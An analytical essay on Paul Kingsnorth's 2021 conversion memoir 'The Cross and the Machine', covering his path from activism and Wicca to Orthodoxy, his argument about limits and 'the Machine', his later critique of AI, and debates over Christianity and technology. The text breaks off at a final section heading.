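# Paul Kingsnorth's essay "The Cross and the Machine" (2021)

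## The essay and the life it recounts

*The Cross and the Machine* (2021) is an autobiographical essay by the English novelist and former environmental activist Paul Kingsnorth. It recounts his path from teenage atheism to baptism in the Orthodox Church, through road protests, Zen Buddhism and a witches' coven. First Things, an American magazine of religion and public life, published it in its June 2021 issue. The magazine combines its June and July issues, which is why Kingsnorth's own copy of the essay is dated July 2021. The essay was online by 12 May, the date on a screenshot at the top of *Paul Kingsnorth Comes Home*, a post about it by the American columnist Rod Dreher in The American Conservative.

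Kingsnorth ends the essay by offering the reader a choice between opposites: surrender or rebellion, sacrifice or conquest, the death of the self or the triumph of the will, the Cross or the machine.

Orthodoxy here means the Eastern Orthodox Church, the family of churches (Greek, Russian, Romanian and others) that split from Rome in the Middle Ages. Kingsnorth uses the word "machine" only three times in the body of the essay and never defines it. In his later writing he capitalizes it, using "the Machine" to mean the alliance of money, state power and technology, and the will to control behind it, that he says is replacing God, nature and rooted communities. The theologian Brad East, reviewing Kingsnorth's 2025 book *Against the Machine* in Commonweal, traces the name to the Welsh poet R. S. Thomas.

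### Kingsnorth before 2021

Kingsnorth, who is from Worcester and turned eighteen in 1990, read modern history at Oxford and joined the early-nineties protests against road-building. Police arrested him once after he and some fifty others chained themselves to a bridge. He worked for Greenpeace and spent two years as deputy editor of the magazine *The Ecologist*. He also wrote a book on the worldwide movement against globalization and another, *Real England* (2008), on what globalization was doing to English pubs, shops and farms.

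By 2007, according to East in Commonweal, Kingsnorth was fed up with the compromises and failures of climate activism, and he withdrew from it. Two years later he and the writer Dougald Hine founded the Dark Mountain Project, a network of writers and artists who had stopped believing that progress would continue or that campaigning would rescue it. Dreher reprints its manifesto's principles in *From Dark Chamber To Baptismal River*, in The American Conservative. One of them rejects the belief that the crises of the age are "problems" awaiting technological or political "solutions", and Kingsnorth uses nearly the same words, with the same scare quotes, in the 2021 essay. He therefore held this view more than a decade before he became a Christian, and the essay adds the diagnosis that the trouble is spiritual.

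In 2014 he moved with his wife and two children to a smallholding in the west of Ireland. That year he also published *The Wake*, a novel about an Anglo-Saxon farmer who fights the Norman Conquest, written in an invented English that uses some Old English words. It was longlisted for the Man Booker Prize. *Beast* (2016) follows a present-day man who has fled civilization and is hunting, or being hunted by, a large cat-like animal. *Alexandria* (2020) is set about a thousand years from now, when most people have given up their bodies to live inside a machine and a small community is holding out. Front Porch Republic's *The Word and the Machine* calls this last novel thoroughly Christian and tentatively suggests that Kingsnorth may have been working out his conversion by writing the trilogy. The novel did come out before his baptism. Between the second and third novels he published *Savage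 Gods*, about losing faith in words, and then swore off writing for a year.

Kingsnorth, a former Greenpeace editor, was an unlikely contributor to First Things. Richard John Neuhaus, a Lutheran pastor who later became a Catholic priest, founded the magazine in 1990 to argue for a public role for religion. Its politics are conservative, and its contributors are mostly traditional Catholics, Protestants, Orthodox Christians and Jews. Its readers would have needed little persuading about God, but Kingsnorth explains what happens in a coven, which would have been less familiar to them.

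### The visitors' book and *Nostos*

The essay begins with Kingsnorth at fifteen or sixteen, in an old church on the way into town with his school friends. In the visitors' book, where other people had written about the beauty and peace of the place, he scrawled threats against Christ and signed them "Satan". The boys kept this up for weeks (he thinks they had been watching the *Omen* films), until somebody whited out the entries and took away the pen. He also admits that he loved old churches, which he could not have told his friends.

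The essay then jumps more than thirty years to early spring 2020, when news of a virus was coming out of China. Kingsnorth was reading *Nostos* (Greek for "homecoming"), the autobiography of the Irish philosopher John Moriarty. Moriarty had dropped the Christianity of his rural childhood, gone to Canada to be an academic, lost faith in academic rationalism too, and moved back to the mountains of Connacht. While walking there one day, he had a vision of a void in which none of his stories held up. He decided that only one prayer was big enough for what he had seen, and found he had become a Christian whether he liked it or not.

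Moriarty's way of telling the Christian story was part of what reached Kingsnorth. He wove the Gospels together with the Book of Job, the *Mahabharata*, the Buddhist scriptures, Irish folk tales and the poems of Wallace Stevens, so a reader who had spent years on Buddhism and myth could follow him without first rejecting them. But one sentence seems to have influenced Kingsnorth more. Moriarty wrote that Christianity's story is "the story of humanity's rebellion against God". Kingsnorth had thought of the religion as a rule book with some miracles attached. If it is a story about rebellion, it already includes him, since he wrote threats in a visitors' book as a boy.

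Kingsnorth builds the essay on that sentence. He presents his teenage atheism as part of the rebellion, and industrial society's treatment of the earth as the same rebellion turned on creation. By the last pages it is directed against everything, including families and biology. The opposing idea of surrender also comes from Moriarty, who had been looking for "a truth I would surrender to". Kingsnorth repeats that phrase twice, like a refrain. At the end he asks the reader to choose between surrender and rebellion, both Moriarty's words, and the essay's last word, "home", is Moriarty's title.

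### Vicars, mountains and Zen

Kingsnorth then goes back to the England of the 1980s. His family never went to church. His best friend, from a Pakistani family, had been to Mecca and fasted for Ramadan, and Islam at least looked alive. At school Kingsnorth got hymns, the Lord's Prayer, nativity plays and the outline of the Christian story. He also encountered two kinds of Church of England vicar. The stuffy vicar was elderly and almost dainty, and drew moral lessons from vineyards and fishing boats for children who wanted to get back to their home computers. The trendy vicar wore jeans, sang folk songs about Jesus being our friend and worked soap operas into his sermons. Kingsnorth thought the trendy vicar was much worse, because the stuffy one was at least otherworldly and teenagers could get pop culture elsewhere without Jesus in it.

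Kingsnorth describes both vicars comically, but he also complains that they told him how to behave without giving him any reason to think that contact with God was possible. He returns to this complaint when he gets to Orthodoxy.

Kingsnorth became an atheist of the Richard Dawkins type, sure that he was cleverer than believers and happy to tell them so. But he kept visiting empty churches, and told nobody. He also spent weeks walking and camping with his father in the hills of England and Wales, where he felt some old power moving through the land and through himself. He quotes Wordsworth on a spirit that "rolls through all things", and says the reader can call it animism or pantheism.

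The usual summary of Kingsnorth, atheist turned Christian, is a little misleading. He says in the essay that his atheism was mostly a matter of arguing with Christians. On *Spirit*, a page of his website, he says he has "never been a scientific materialist", and East doubts that he was ever an outright atheist. He plainly disbelieved in the God of the vicars, but it is much less clear that he ever thought matter was all there is.

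Years of activism then pushed him toward religion. He came to see the ecological crisis as a crisis of limits, meaning the bounds that nature, tradition or divine law set on human wants, and therefore as a spiritual crisis. He went looking for a spiritual tradition with rules. The market stalls with their dreamcatchers and weekend drumming workshops repelled him, because a customer could have his own wishes magnified there without having to give anything up. He did not think to ask a vicar. He believed that Christianity, with its biblical instruction to subdue the earth, had helped cause the ecological damage.

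For his fortieth birthday, Kingsnorth treated himself to a week-long Zen retreat in a Welsh farmhouse with no electricity. The effect astonished him, and he practiced *zazen*, the seated meditation of Zen, for the next five or six years. He still speaks of Buddhism with respect, as a serious path whose practices work. But he felt that it lacked love, and he found, with some embarrassment, that he wanted to worship.

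"In the Black Chamber" (2014), an essay from those years, is a useful check on the later memoir because Kingsnorth wrote it without knowing he would become a Christian. Dreher quotes it at length in The American Conservative. Kingsnorth had taken his children into the cave of Niaux in the French Pyrenees, where the prehistoric paintings filled him with an awe he could not shake off. He called it a meeting with the sacred. He wrote that the modern world no longer sees nature as alive: "it is a machine, not an animal". He also described that world as one of "monocultures and monotheisms". The machine was already his image for what had gone wrong, but in 2014 he associated belief in one God with it, and by 2021 he set that belief against it.

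### The coven and the concert

Kingsnorth reasoned that since he found God in nature, he needed a nature religion, so he joined his local Wiccan coven. Wicca is a modern pagan religion from mid-twentieth-century England, with initiation, ritual magic and the worship of a goddess and a horned god. Its founder, Gerald Gardner, claimed to have discovered the remains of a pre-Christian cult. Kingsnorth says Gardner was "fibbing", though he finds the result strangely coherent. Initiates copy out a book of laws by hand. They are all priests or priestesses, so Kingsnorth's remark that he became "a priest of the witch gods" implies no special rank. His coven met in the woods at full moon, and he enjoyed it, including wearing the cloak. He reports that the magic worked, but adds, "Who it works for is another question."

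Then he dreamed of Jesus. When he woke, he wrote down what he had heard and drew the face he had seen. The gist was that Christ was to be the next step on his path. The dream reminded him of an anniversary dinner a few months earlier, when his wife had suddenly told him he was going to become a Christian, though she could not say why she thought so. After the dream, Christians seemed to turn up everywhere. Strangers emailed him, priests wanted help with their writing, and a man from Africa messaged him on Facebook to say that God had told him in a dream to convert Kingsnorth, and that the book to read was nature. Kingsnorth began to feel "hunted". He protests that he was a Zen witch and had no interest in Christianity.

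One evening Kingsnorth was sitting in the kitchen of the house where the coven had its temple, waiting to start an important ritual. When he got up he became dizzy and violently sick, and he felt that something was physically preventing him from going in. The last episode took place in a hotel function room, at a concert given by his son's music school. As he walked to his chair, he saw how everyone in the room was connected, and he felt such strong love for them all that he had to stagger out and sit down in the corridor. He writes that he knew then that he had just become a Christian.

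Kingsnorth does not try to prove these experiences. He says they have no rational explanation and that there is no point in arguing with him about them. He denies that his faith is irrational, since the Christian account of human nature came to fit his experience better than secular materialism did, but that was not why he converted: "I became a Christian because I knew, suddenly, that it was true." The essay is thus a conversion memoir that contains an argument about culture, nature and limits, though Kingsnorth expressly declines to rest his faith on argument.

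As evidence, the episodes are one man's testimony. Kingsnorth felt nauseous before a ritual he already half suspected was playacting, and he felt a rush of emotion among children at a concert. Both experiences have ordinary explanations, which he does not rule out. He also arranges the story partly in hindsight, so that the remark at dinner counts as a sign because of what happened later.

The order of events is also less clear than it first appears. Kingsnorth gives no date for the dream, the illness or the concert, and says he cannot remember how long after the illness the concert came, so it is hard to tell where reading Moriarty fits among them. Dreher's February 2021 report in The American Conservative adds some detail. It reprints a statement from Kingsnorth's website in which he says that he began 2020 as "an eclectic eco-pagan" and ended it a practicing Christian, and which lists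 Daoism, Sufism and other explorations that he leaves out of the essay. Dreher adds that the two men had been in touch by email about a year earlier, that Kingsnorth was by then exploring Christianity a good deal, and that he had recommended a book on Orthodox spirituality, Kyriacos Markides's *The Mountain of Silence*. This doesn't contradict the essay, but it suggests that Kingsnorth was seeking out the church through his reading at about the time he felt it was pursuing him.

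### The river

After becoming a Christian, Kingsnorth needed a church, and he says he found one in the last place he expected. He was baptised into the Romanian Orthodox Church in the freezing water of the River Shannon on 6 January 2021, the feast of Theophany, when the Orthodox celebrate the baptism of Christ. In the essay, which came out that spring, Kingsnorth writes "this January". Dreher gives the feast and the day, and says Kingsnorth sent him a photograph of the moment he came out of the water. Some later accounts wrongly date the baptism to January 2020, when, by his own statement, Kingsnorth was still a pagan.

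Kingsnorth's account of Orthodoxy answers the two vicars fairly exactly. He describes a mystical path, rather than the "dusty moral template" he had expected, with living saints and a God who is present everywhere and moves "in the mountains and the waters". He did not have to disown what he had felt at sixteen, when something seemed to roll through the Welsh hills, but he had to give up his idea of freedom. He had grown up thinking that freedom meant an absence of constraint. In Orthodoxy he learned to call that slavery to the passions, or disordered desires, and he thinks this neatly describes his first thirty years.

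Kingsnorth had been baptized four months before the essay appeared, and he calls himself "a new and green pupil" who can talk for hours but had better start walking. He describes a monastery chapel before dawn, with snow outside and two nuns chanting, and says it is best not to explain it. He also had a vision of his own, "like Moriarty", in autumn rain in the Maumturk mountains of Connemara. It showed him what the earth would have become if Christians had done as Christ told them.

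## The argument: limits, the sacred and the machine

Kingsnorth's vision in the Maumturks joined his new faith to an argument he had been making since his years as a campaigner. Most of that argument needs no Christian premise. He runs through it in a few paragraphs of the First Things essay, so a fair version has to fill in some of the links. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. Industrial economies grow by multiplying wants, and nothing inside them tells anyone when to stop. The ecological crisis is therefore a crisis of limits.
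2. How much people want, and when they feel they have had enough, depends largely on what their culture teaches them. A crisis of limits is therefore a crisis of culture.
3. A culture's teaching about "enough" rests on some account of how human beings, the rest of nature and the divine are related. A crisis of culture is therefore a crisis of spirit.
4. Every culture that lasts has such an account at its core, and treats living within limits as a religious duty as well as a practical need. Only the modern West does not.
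5. People who stop believing in anything beyond the world do not stop worshipping. As G. K. Chesterton put it, "they will worship the strongest thing in the world."
6. In the modern West the strongest thing is the power of money and technology, so Westerners are building "a machine to replace God".
7. Better policies or cleaner machines cannot heal such a culture. Only a return to a sacred center can.

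### From limits to spirit

Kingsnorth relies on two economists for his opening claim. The Austrian Leopold Kohr argued in *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957) that all social misery has a single cause, bigness. E. F. Schumacher, who wrote *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), called Kohr his "guiding spirit", according to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics. Kingsnorth's earlier essay *A Crisis of Bigness*, written after the bank bailouts of 2008, applied Kohr's idea to banks, corporations, and a human economy so large that it has altered the atmosphere.

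Kohr's remedy was to break big units into small ones. He did not think the answer was to make people morally better, so a reader can agree with him about limits without considering culture, let alone God. Schumacher is more useful to Kingsnorth here. He thought that economics depends on beliefs about what life is for, wrote a chapter on "Buddhist economics", and became a Catholic two years before *Small Is Beautiful* came out.

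The ozone layer is awkward for Kingsnorth's old Dark Mountain conviction that the ecological crisis has no technical or political solution. In the 1980s governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, manufacturers found substitutes, and the layer is now slowly recovering, without anyone having needed a spiritual change. Kingsnorth could fairly answer that this was an easy case, involving a few chemicals that nobody wanted for their own sake, whereas climate change comes from nearly everything a rich society does. Climate change may prove too hard for treaties and engineers, but he treats that question of fact as already settled.

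The meaning of "limits" also shifts, because Kingsnorth groups natural law, cultural tradition and ecological boundaries together. A fishery collapses if people take too many fish, whatever they believe, but a society can change its rules about marriage without depleting its fish stocks. He makes the same connection in a Substack essay of May 2021, "The Dream of the Rood" (subtitled *Who sits on the empty throne?*). There he says that the West has no better argument left against greed than against "total sexual licence", because both restraints depended on the same Christian story. In medieval Europe they mostly did, but it doesn't follow that a society has to keep or lose them together.

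### What lasting cultures do

Kingsnorth is certain that every living culture in history has had a spiritual core. He is less sure that every lasting culture accepts limits, and qualifies that claim with "I suspect". He gives no examples to support either claim, though his argument depends heavily on both. The second claim also risks being circular, because a culture that ignores its limits and collapses no longer counts as a lasting culture, so it can't be a counterexample.

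Some historical evidence supports him. In parts of Polynesia, a chief or priest could lay a *rāhui*, a sacred ban, on a reef or forest until the fish or birds recovered. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, and the pasture stayed productive for centuries. But the Polynesians who settled New Zealand around 1300 hunted the moa, a family of giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two hundred years. China had Daoist and Buddhist traditions of reverence for mountains and forests, yet its people cleared most of the forests long before modern industry. The people of Törbel were Catholics, but their cow rule was ordinary village law and would have worked as well without a theology.

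Restraint and reverence often go together, but each also occurs without the other. In *Against The Machine*, a blog review of Kingsnorth's 2025 book, Perlot accuses him of romanticizing aboriginal and non-Western peoples. The 2021 essay is open to the same charge when it generalizes about societies from "the smallest tribe to the largest civilization".

Kingsnorth does offer one example in the Substack essay, taken from *After Virtue* (1981) by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Captain Cook's sailors found that Polynesian men and women were forbidden to eat together, and that nobody could tell them why. MacIntyre thought that such taboos first make sense within a set of background beliefs. Later, people forget the beliefs but keep the rule, which is then easy to overturn. MacIntyre believed that Western morality had reached this condition, and Kingsnorth thinks the last taboos are now falling.

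The Polynesian case doesn't obviously support his argument, though. Parts of Polynesia abolished the taboos some decades after Cook's visits, and Kingsnorth admits that there were few obvious consequences at first. He explains this by saying that the core of the culture had already died, and that New England missionaries then filled the gap. This may well be right, but it makes the theory very hard to test. A society that falls apart after losing its taboos fits the theory, and so does one that carries on, since its sacred order must already have been dead.

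### Who sits on the throne

In the Substack essay, Kingsnorth gives a more definite meaning to Chesterton's remark about worship, which might otherwise sound like a figure of speech. He writes that there is a throne at the heart of every culture, and that whoever sits on it is "the force you take your instruction from". To worship something in this sense is to obey it without asking why.

That also explains how Kingsnorth can say both that every culture has a sacred order, meaning a shared belief about the divine on which it rests, and that the modern West has none. He seems to mean that Westerners deny having a god but in practice treat money as one. His account of how this happened comes from Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of civilizational decline. In this account, medieval Christendom tightly restricted merchants. Revolutionaries from 1789 to 1968 then destroyed the old obligations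 in the name of liberty or equality but failed to replace them with anything lasting, which made it easier for capitalism to take over.

If unbelief leads people to worship money and machines, the least religious rich countries should be the most devoted to them. They aren't, at least not in any simple way, since Americans are far more religious than Swedes and also emit far more carbon dioxide per person. Kingsnorth could reply that American religion accepted the market long ago. That is plausible, but then the outcome depends on the kind of religion a people has, and "a sacred center" is too vague a cure.

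### Two ideas of freedom

Kingsnorth objects to defining freedom as a lack of constraint because, in an economy that depends on stirring up appetite, a man can be unconstrained and still be controlled by cravings he never chose. On the Orthodox view of the passions, he is a slave however many options he has. Kingsnorth writes, "True freedom, it turns out, is to give up your will and follow God's."

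Kingsnorth's claim that a person can be unconstrained and still unfree is less paradoxical than it sounds. Nobody stops an alcoholic with money from going to the bar across the road, but his craving may make him less free than the people around him. The claim that the cure is to follow God's will needs more support, because Stoics and Zen teachers also promise release from craving.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin set out an old worry about this second idea of freedom in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. If being free means obeying a higher will, somebody will claim to know what that will requires, force people to comply, and call it liberation. Kingsnorth's safeguard is the character of the God he has in mind. He writes that nobody who truly lived by Christ's teachings could build an empire. Christians have built several empires, and he concedes in the Substack essay that Christendom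 regularly betrayed those teachings.

He hasn't really given up the first idea of freedom either. "I'm all for liberty," he says in the Substack essay, and he has since described his family's smallholding as an attempt to keep some freedom from digital control. He wants to surrender his will to God, and to do that he needs governments and companies to leave him alone.

This idea of surrender is why he sets the Cross against the machine. In his retelling of Genesis in the Substack essay, God forbids the fruit of knowledge only until humans are mature enough to use it for the good of everything in the garden. Their mistake is to take it early, for the sake of power. Christ, who has all power, does the reverse by coming as a barefoot craftsman and letting people kill him. The machine, then, is the same seizure of power on an industrial scale, and seizing more power cannot undo it. Rod Dreher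 applies this to politics in The American Conservative, complaining that the American right is trying "to fight the Machine with the Machine".

This is a clear and rather powerful account of what Kingsnorth finds in Christianity, but it is too simple as an account of a choice that everybody faces. Somebody can accept a limit on how much he flies or buys without putting his self to death, and a Zen monk who wants the self to die can pursue that without Christianity.

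### The step to Christ

Even if the argument from limits fully succeeds, it establishes only the need for a sacred order. In the passage Dreher quotes, Kingsnorth says that such an order need not be Christian. It "could be Islamic, Hindu or Daoist", or rest on the veneration of ancestors or the worship of Odin. Elsewhere in the same essay, he says that whether the Christian faith is true is, in one sense, "beside the point", because upheaval follows the death of any sacred order.

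At most, a Westerner could conclude from this that Christianity is the order his own culture happened to have. That would be a reason to value Christianity for its social effects, and Kingsnorth doesn't want that kind of reason. He quotes the historian Christopher Lasch's warning in *First Things* that God, rather than culture, is the proper object of unconditional reverence. So the argument about culture cannot lead him to Christ, and by his own standards it shouldn't. His turn to Christ has to rest on his experiences of 2020 alone, above all the sudden certainty.

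The American psychologist William James sensibly argued in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) that mystical states usually have authority over the people who have them, and rightly so, but that outsiders have no duty to accept them uncritically. He added that such states at least undermine the sole authority of the ordinary rational mind by making other kinds of truth seem possible. Kingsnorth claims about as much when he says there is no point in arguing with him.

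To a reader who trusts his honesty, his testimony does show that a man with his politics and his love of wild places could become a Christian without giving up either. Dreher goes further and expects Kingsnorth's example to open other people to the faith. He quotes Tibor Fischer's novel *Under the Frog*, in which a young Hungarian decides that the best argument for Christianity is that the cleverest person he knows believes it. But Kingsnorth was just as clever when he was a Wiccan, and he still reports that the magic worked. If his word is evidence for Christianity, it should be some evidence for Wicca too. He deals with this by doubting whom the magic served, but that is a Christian doubt, which a witch wouldn't share.

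Kingsnorth also compares the traditions he has tried. In *Occasionally Asked Questions*, a page on his website, he says that Zen, Daoism, Sufism, Wicca and the rest "all taught me something, but not enough", and that by the end of 2020 a long-standing ache had gone. His five years of Zen give the comparison some weight, but he had given Christianity about one year when he published the essay. The end of the ache shows that he found what he needed, but it doesn't show that Christ rose from the dead.

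### The Machine defined, and applied to AI

In the essay Kingsnorth neither defines the machine nor mentions artificial intelligence. He comes nearest to AI when he describes the world that industry is making with adjectives such as "digitized" and "always-on". He defined the machine later, in *Against the Machine*. Word on Fire's *Modernity and the Machine* (2025) quotes the fullest definition, in which money, state power and technology together wage "an ongoing war against roots and against limits", with the final aim of replacing nature with technology and so giving human beings total control. Charles Carman's *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, in The New Atlantis, quotes another, "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". Reviewers complain that this covers far too much, but the two definitions fit together, because the
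second describes an impulse and the first describes the institutions that people build when they give in to it.

They also change the argument of 2021. If the Machine begins as a tendency in everybody, the modern West can't be the only culture to have it. Repp, in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, points out that Kingsnorth tells a story of the Machine's distinctly modern origins and then finds it in ancient Egypt. One could answer that all peoples feel the pull and that only modern Westerners made a virtue of giving in to it. Egypt is still a problem, because it suggests that a sacred order may start the Machine as well as restrain it. The Egyptians had a sacred order for some three thousand years, and the god-king at the top of it could put thousands of laborers to work on a pyramid. Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology from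 whom Kingsnorth takes much of his idea of the Machine, thought that divine kingship made the first great human machine possible.

Kingsnorth applied the idea to AI in "The Universal", a Substack essay of 13 April 2023. In the shorter version that The Free Press ran that year, he starts from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who thought that every tool extends some human capacity and that electronic technology extends consciousness. He notes that some AI developers feel a duty to "usher" a new intelligence into the world, and he asks who is coming in. He borrows an image, though not the theology, from the Austrian occultist Rudolf Steiner, who predicted the arrival of Ahriman, a spirit of matter and cold calculation. He thinks the world's computers look like "a body whose mind is in the process of developing", and he calls the Machine "our new god". His evidence is some resemblances and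 the developers' own talk of building God, which shows what certain engineers believe but very little about spirits. His remedy is ascesis, the Christian practice of self-denial, applied to technology. He has no smartphone and turns off his computer at weekends, and he thinks some people may need to leave the internet for good. By February 2026 he also had a campaign. *Writers Against AI* asks writers to pledge not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support people whose work is entirely human-made. In its November/December 2026 issue the Christian magazine Touchstone reprinted another of his Substack essays on machine intelligence, *Against the Machine*, subtitled "On Refusing the Temptation to Make & Be Gods". It begins with a 1993 paper by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* predicted that people would have the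 means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. One of the four routes Vinge listed was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, which is close to the body that Kingsnorth describes.

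## Western Christianity, Orthodoxy and technological progress

Kingsnorth says little about the Western and Eastern churches in the 2021 First Things essay, and none of it explains where the machine came from. He had passed over Christianity in his spiritual search because he "knew" that its command to subdue the earth made it "part of the problem", and he never says how much of this he still believes. Near the end he dismisses the defenders of "a remnant Christendom" that, in his view, seems to have very little to do with Christ. He writes that he found in Orthodoxy a Christianity that had "retained its ancient heart".

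The word "retained" implies that other churches lost theirs, but Kingsnorth doesn't say when or how, or what the loss had to do with factories. The closest he comes to giving a date is an epigraph from Moriarty, who says that Europeans have been disinheriting themselves "since the sixteenth century". His main complaint about the Church of England of his two vicars is that it was feeble. That may mean it failed to stop the machine, which is a less serious charge than having helped to build it.

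Kingsnorth makes the more serious charge elsewhere. In *Seeing our planet as a factory floor*, which a website reposted in March 2021, he writes that the story of human centrality dominates the Western view of the world and began with the Christian idea that God created the world for humans. Carman's review in The New Atlantis quotes a passage of *Against the Machine* (2025) in which he says that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, the two most influential thinkers of the Latin church, helped to separate humanity from nature and nature from God.

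### Latin and Greek Christianity

The American medievalist Lynn White made the best-known version of this charge in "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis", published in *Science* in 1967. He argued that pagans believed every tree, spring and hill had its own spirit, and that they had to placate a tree's spirit before felling it. Christians, in his account, rejected these spirits and taught that God had made the rest of creation for human use, which removed this restraint on felling trees.

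Greek Christians believed this too, but White noted that the Greek East seemed to have produced no marked technical innovation after Greek fire, an incendiary weapon of the late seventh century. He attributed the difference to theology. Greeks thought of sin as blindness and salvation as illumination, while Latins thought of sin as wrongdoing and salvation as right conduct. As White put it, "The Greek saint contemplates; the Western saint acts." Greeks and Latins also came to interpret nature differently. Greeks still saw it as a set of symbols, in which the ant was a sermon to the lazy. By the thirteenth century, Latin scholars were working out the optics of the rainbow and believed they were learning how God's mind worked.

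White's physical evidence included the heavy plow, which some northern European peasants were using by the late seventh century, and the illustrated calendars that the Franks began making shortly before 830. Older calendars showed the months as passive figures, while the Frankish ones showed men plowing, chopping trees and butchering pigs.

White also comes close to Kingsnorth in thinking that more science and technology would not end the crisis until people found a new religion or rethought their old one. But he suggested turning to Francis of Assisi, a Western saint.

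The weak part of his argument is the link between theology and technology. A heavy plow suits the wet clay of northern Europe but would have been little use on thin, dry Greek soil, regardless of Greek theology. China, whose culture was not based on Genesis, was ahead of both Western and Eastern Christendom for centuries in iron-making, printing and gunpowder. The first steam engines came about thirteen hundred years after Augustine, so if his theology was a cause, other causes must have contributed a good deal.

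Kingsnorth's charge against Augustine and Aquinas is closer to the work of Philip Sherrard, an English convert to Orthodoxy who lived in Greece and helped to translate the *Philokalia*, a collection of Orthodox writings on prayer. Wayfare's *Choosing God or the Machine* lists Sherrard among the thinkers on whom the 2025 book draws, so he is probably a source for the charge. In *The Rape of Man and Nature* (1987), Sherrard argued roughly that Augustine treated nature after the Fall as cut off from grace, and that Aquinas then let people use reason to study created things without looking for God in them. After that, scientists could leave God out altogether. Sherrard thought modern science was a mistake from the start, however people used it.

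The Orthodox alternative, as Sherrard understood it, comes from Gregory Palamas, a fourteenth-century monk. Palamas taught that nobody can know God's essence, but that God's energies, meaning his activity, are truly God and run through everything he has made. Kingsnorth's description of the divine as "everywhere present" appears to echo an Orthodox prayer to the Holy Spirit that opens most services. That prayer would naturally appeal to Kingsnorth, who had felt some power rolling through the Welsh hills.

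The charge is at best half right as history. Augustine did hold that the commandment against killing does not protect animals, since they do not share our reason, and Aquinas agreed. That separates humanity from the rest of nature, but the other separation, of nature from God, is much harder to find. Aquinas argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that God is in all things, and "innermostly", because they exist only while he keeps them in being. Sherrard could reply that this is the presence of a cause in its effects, and that Palamas meant something more intimate. Theologians can reasonably argue about that, but I know of no evidence that the difference ever affected how people farmed.

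The Greek Fathers put humans at the center too. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa explained that God made man last because a king should not arrive before his palace is ready.

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox churchgoer, is harder to fit into the contrast. He taught that humanity has one common task, to bring every dead ancestor back to life by scientific means. People would learn to collect the scattered particles of the dead, control the weather and settle other planets, since the earth would not have room for everybody. He based this on a central belief of his faith, that Christ had defeated death, and argued that Christians should work to raise the dead instead of waiting for it to happen. The philosopher Vladimir Solovyov admired him enthusiastically for a time, and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky read in Fedorov's library as a teenager.

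Kingsnorth could answer that Fedorov was a crank whom the church never endorsed, and the Orthodox theologian Georges Florovsky thought Fedorov's outlook was mostly not Christian. But Kingsnorth treats greed and the will to control as one thing, and Fedorov was an Orthodox ascetic who overcame greed yet built his philosophy on control. He lived on almost nothing, gave away much of his salary and despised the manufacture of luxuries. He thought people should strictly limit their desires, but he accepted no limit on what they should be able to do.

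Orthodoxy has also not been an especially rich source of arguments against technology. A reader commenting on Kingsnorth's Substack asked him for Orthodox authors who seriously criticize it, having found only Sherrard and a little in Solovyov. The same reader easily listed Catholics, including Georges Bernanos, Thomas Merton and Ivan Illich. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but other Western Christians could be added to the list. Jacques Ellul, who wrote *The Technological Society*, was a French Protestant, and R. S. Thomas, the poet from whom Kingsnorth seems to have taken the name "the Machine", was an Anglican vicar.

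Francis Bacon, another Anglican, offers a more direct link between Western Christianity and the machine. In First Things' *Christianity and Civilization*, the magazine's editor, R. R. Reno, names him as an early architect of the Machine. Bacon wrote in 1620 that man lost both his innocence and his dominion over creation at the Fall, and that religion could partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. The founders of the Royal Society admired Bacon, and his Christian argument for technology is much better evidence for the link than anything in Augustine. But it places the wrong turn in early modern England, about where Moriarty's epigraph puts it, many centuries after Greek and Latin Christians had begun to think differently from each other.

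### The Erasmus Lecture

Kingsnorth's fullest public statement on the subject was the annual Erasmus Lecture, which he gave at the Union League Club in New York on 28 October 2024. It has little to do with the differences between Western Christianity and Orthodoxy. The notice for the lecture, First Things' *Against Christian Civilization* (2024), calls the idea of religion as a "social glue", whether or not it is true, "a deadly trap". In the lecture, Kingsnorth also makes the much bigger claim that the teaching of Christ is at odds with civilization itself.

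The version of *Against Christian Civilization* published in First Things opens at the battlefield of Little Bighorn, then turns to Ohiyesa, or Charles Eastman, a Santee Dakota who became a doctor, a writer and a Christian. Eastman concluded that there was no such thing as Christian civilization, and that "Christianity and modern civilization are opposed and irreconcilable". Kingsnorth presents this as the verdict of Eastman's last years, but Eastman published it in *The Soul of the Indian* in 1911 and lived until 1939. In *From the Deep Woods to Civilization* (1916), Eastman was grateful for much that civilization had taught him and said he favored "development and progress along social and spiritual lines". Kingsnorth also extends Eastman's verdict on modern civilization to "all civilization".

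Kingsnorth argues from Genesis that God made humans to be vegetarian gardeners, and that after they disobeyed, "Cities happened. Civilization happened." Genesis partly supports him, since its first city-builder is Cain, the first murderer. Israel later demands a king despite God's warning, and when God comes in person, it is as a poor carpenter, whom the city tortures and kills. Kingsnorth then lists Christ's hardest sayings, on giving everything away, not resisting evil and leaving the dead unburied, and says that obeying any one of them would make it impossible to build a civilization.

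Kingsnorth calls the opposite attitude civilizational Christianity, which puts civilization first. One of his examples is Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a Somali-born writer and former New Atheist, who announced her conversion in 2023 in an essay mostly about defending the West from China, Russia, Islamism and "woke ideology". Another is the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who made a film telling the churches to give young men adventure and purpose. Kingsnorth points out that Peterson never mentions Christ in it. This is the best part of the lecture, and it is funny, though he judges Hirsi Ali rather hastily, since she also wrote that she had found life without spiritual solace unendurable.

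He then measures the West against the seven deadly sins. Greed and envy drive the economy, advertisers exploit lust, wrath drives politics, and a "leisure industry" makes money from sloth. He traces the list to Evagrius Ponticus, a fourth-century monk who counted eight passions. But Evagrius was writing for hermits in the Egyptian desert, who had left the cities, owned almost nothing, and still struggled with gluttony, lust and pride. Kingsnorth can fairly say that an economy built on advertising makes the passions worse, but the desert monks are poor evidence that civilization produces them.

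### The defense of civilization, and Kingsnorth's reply

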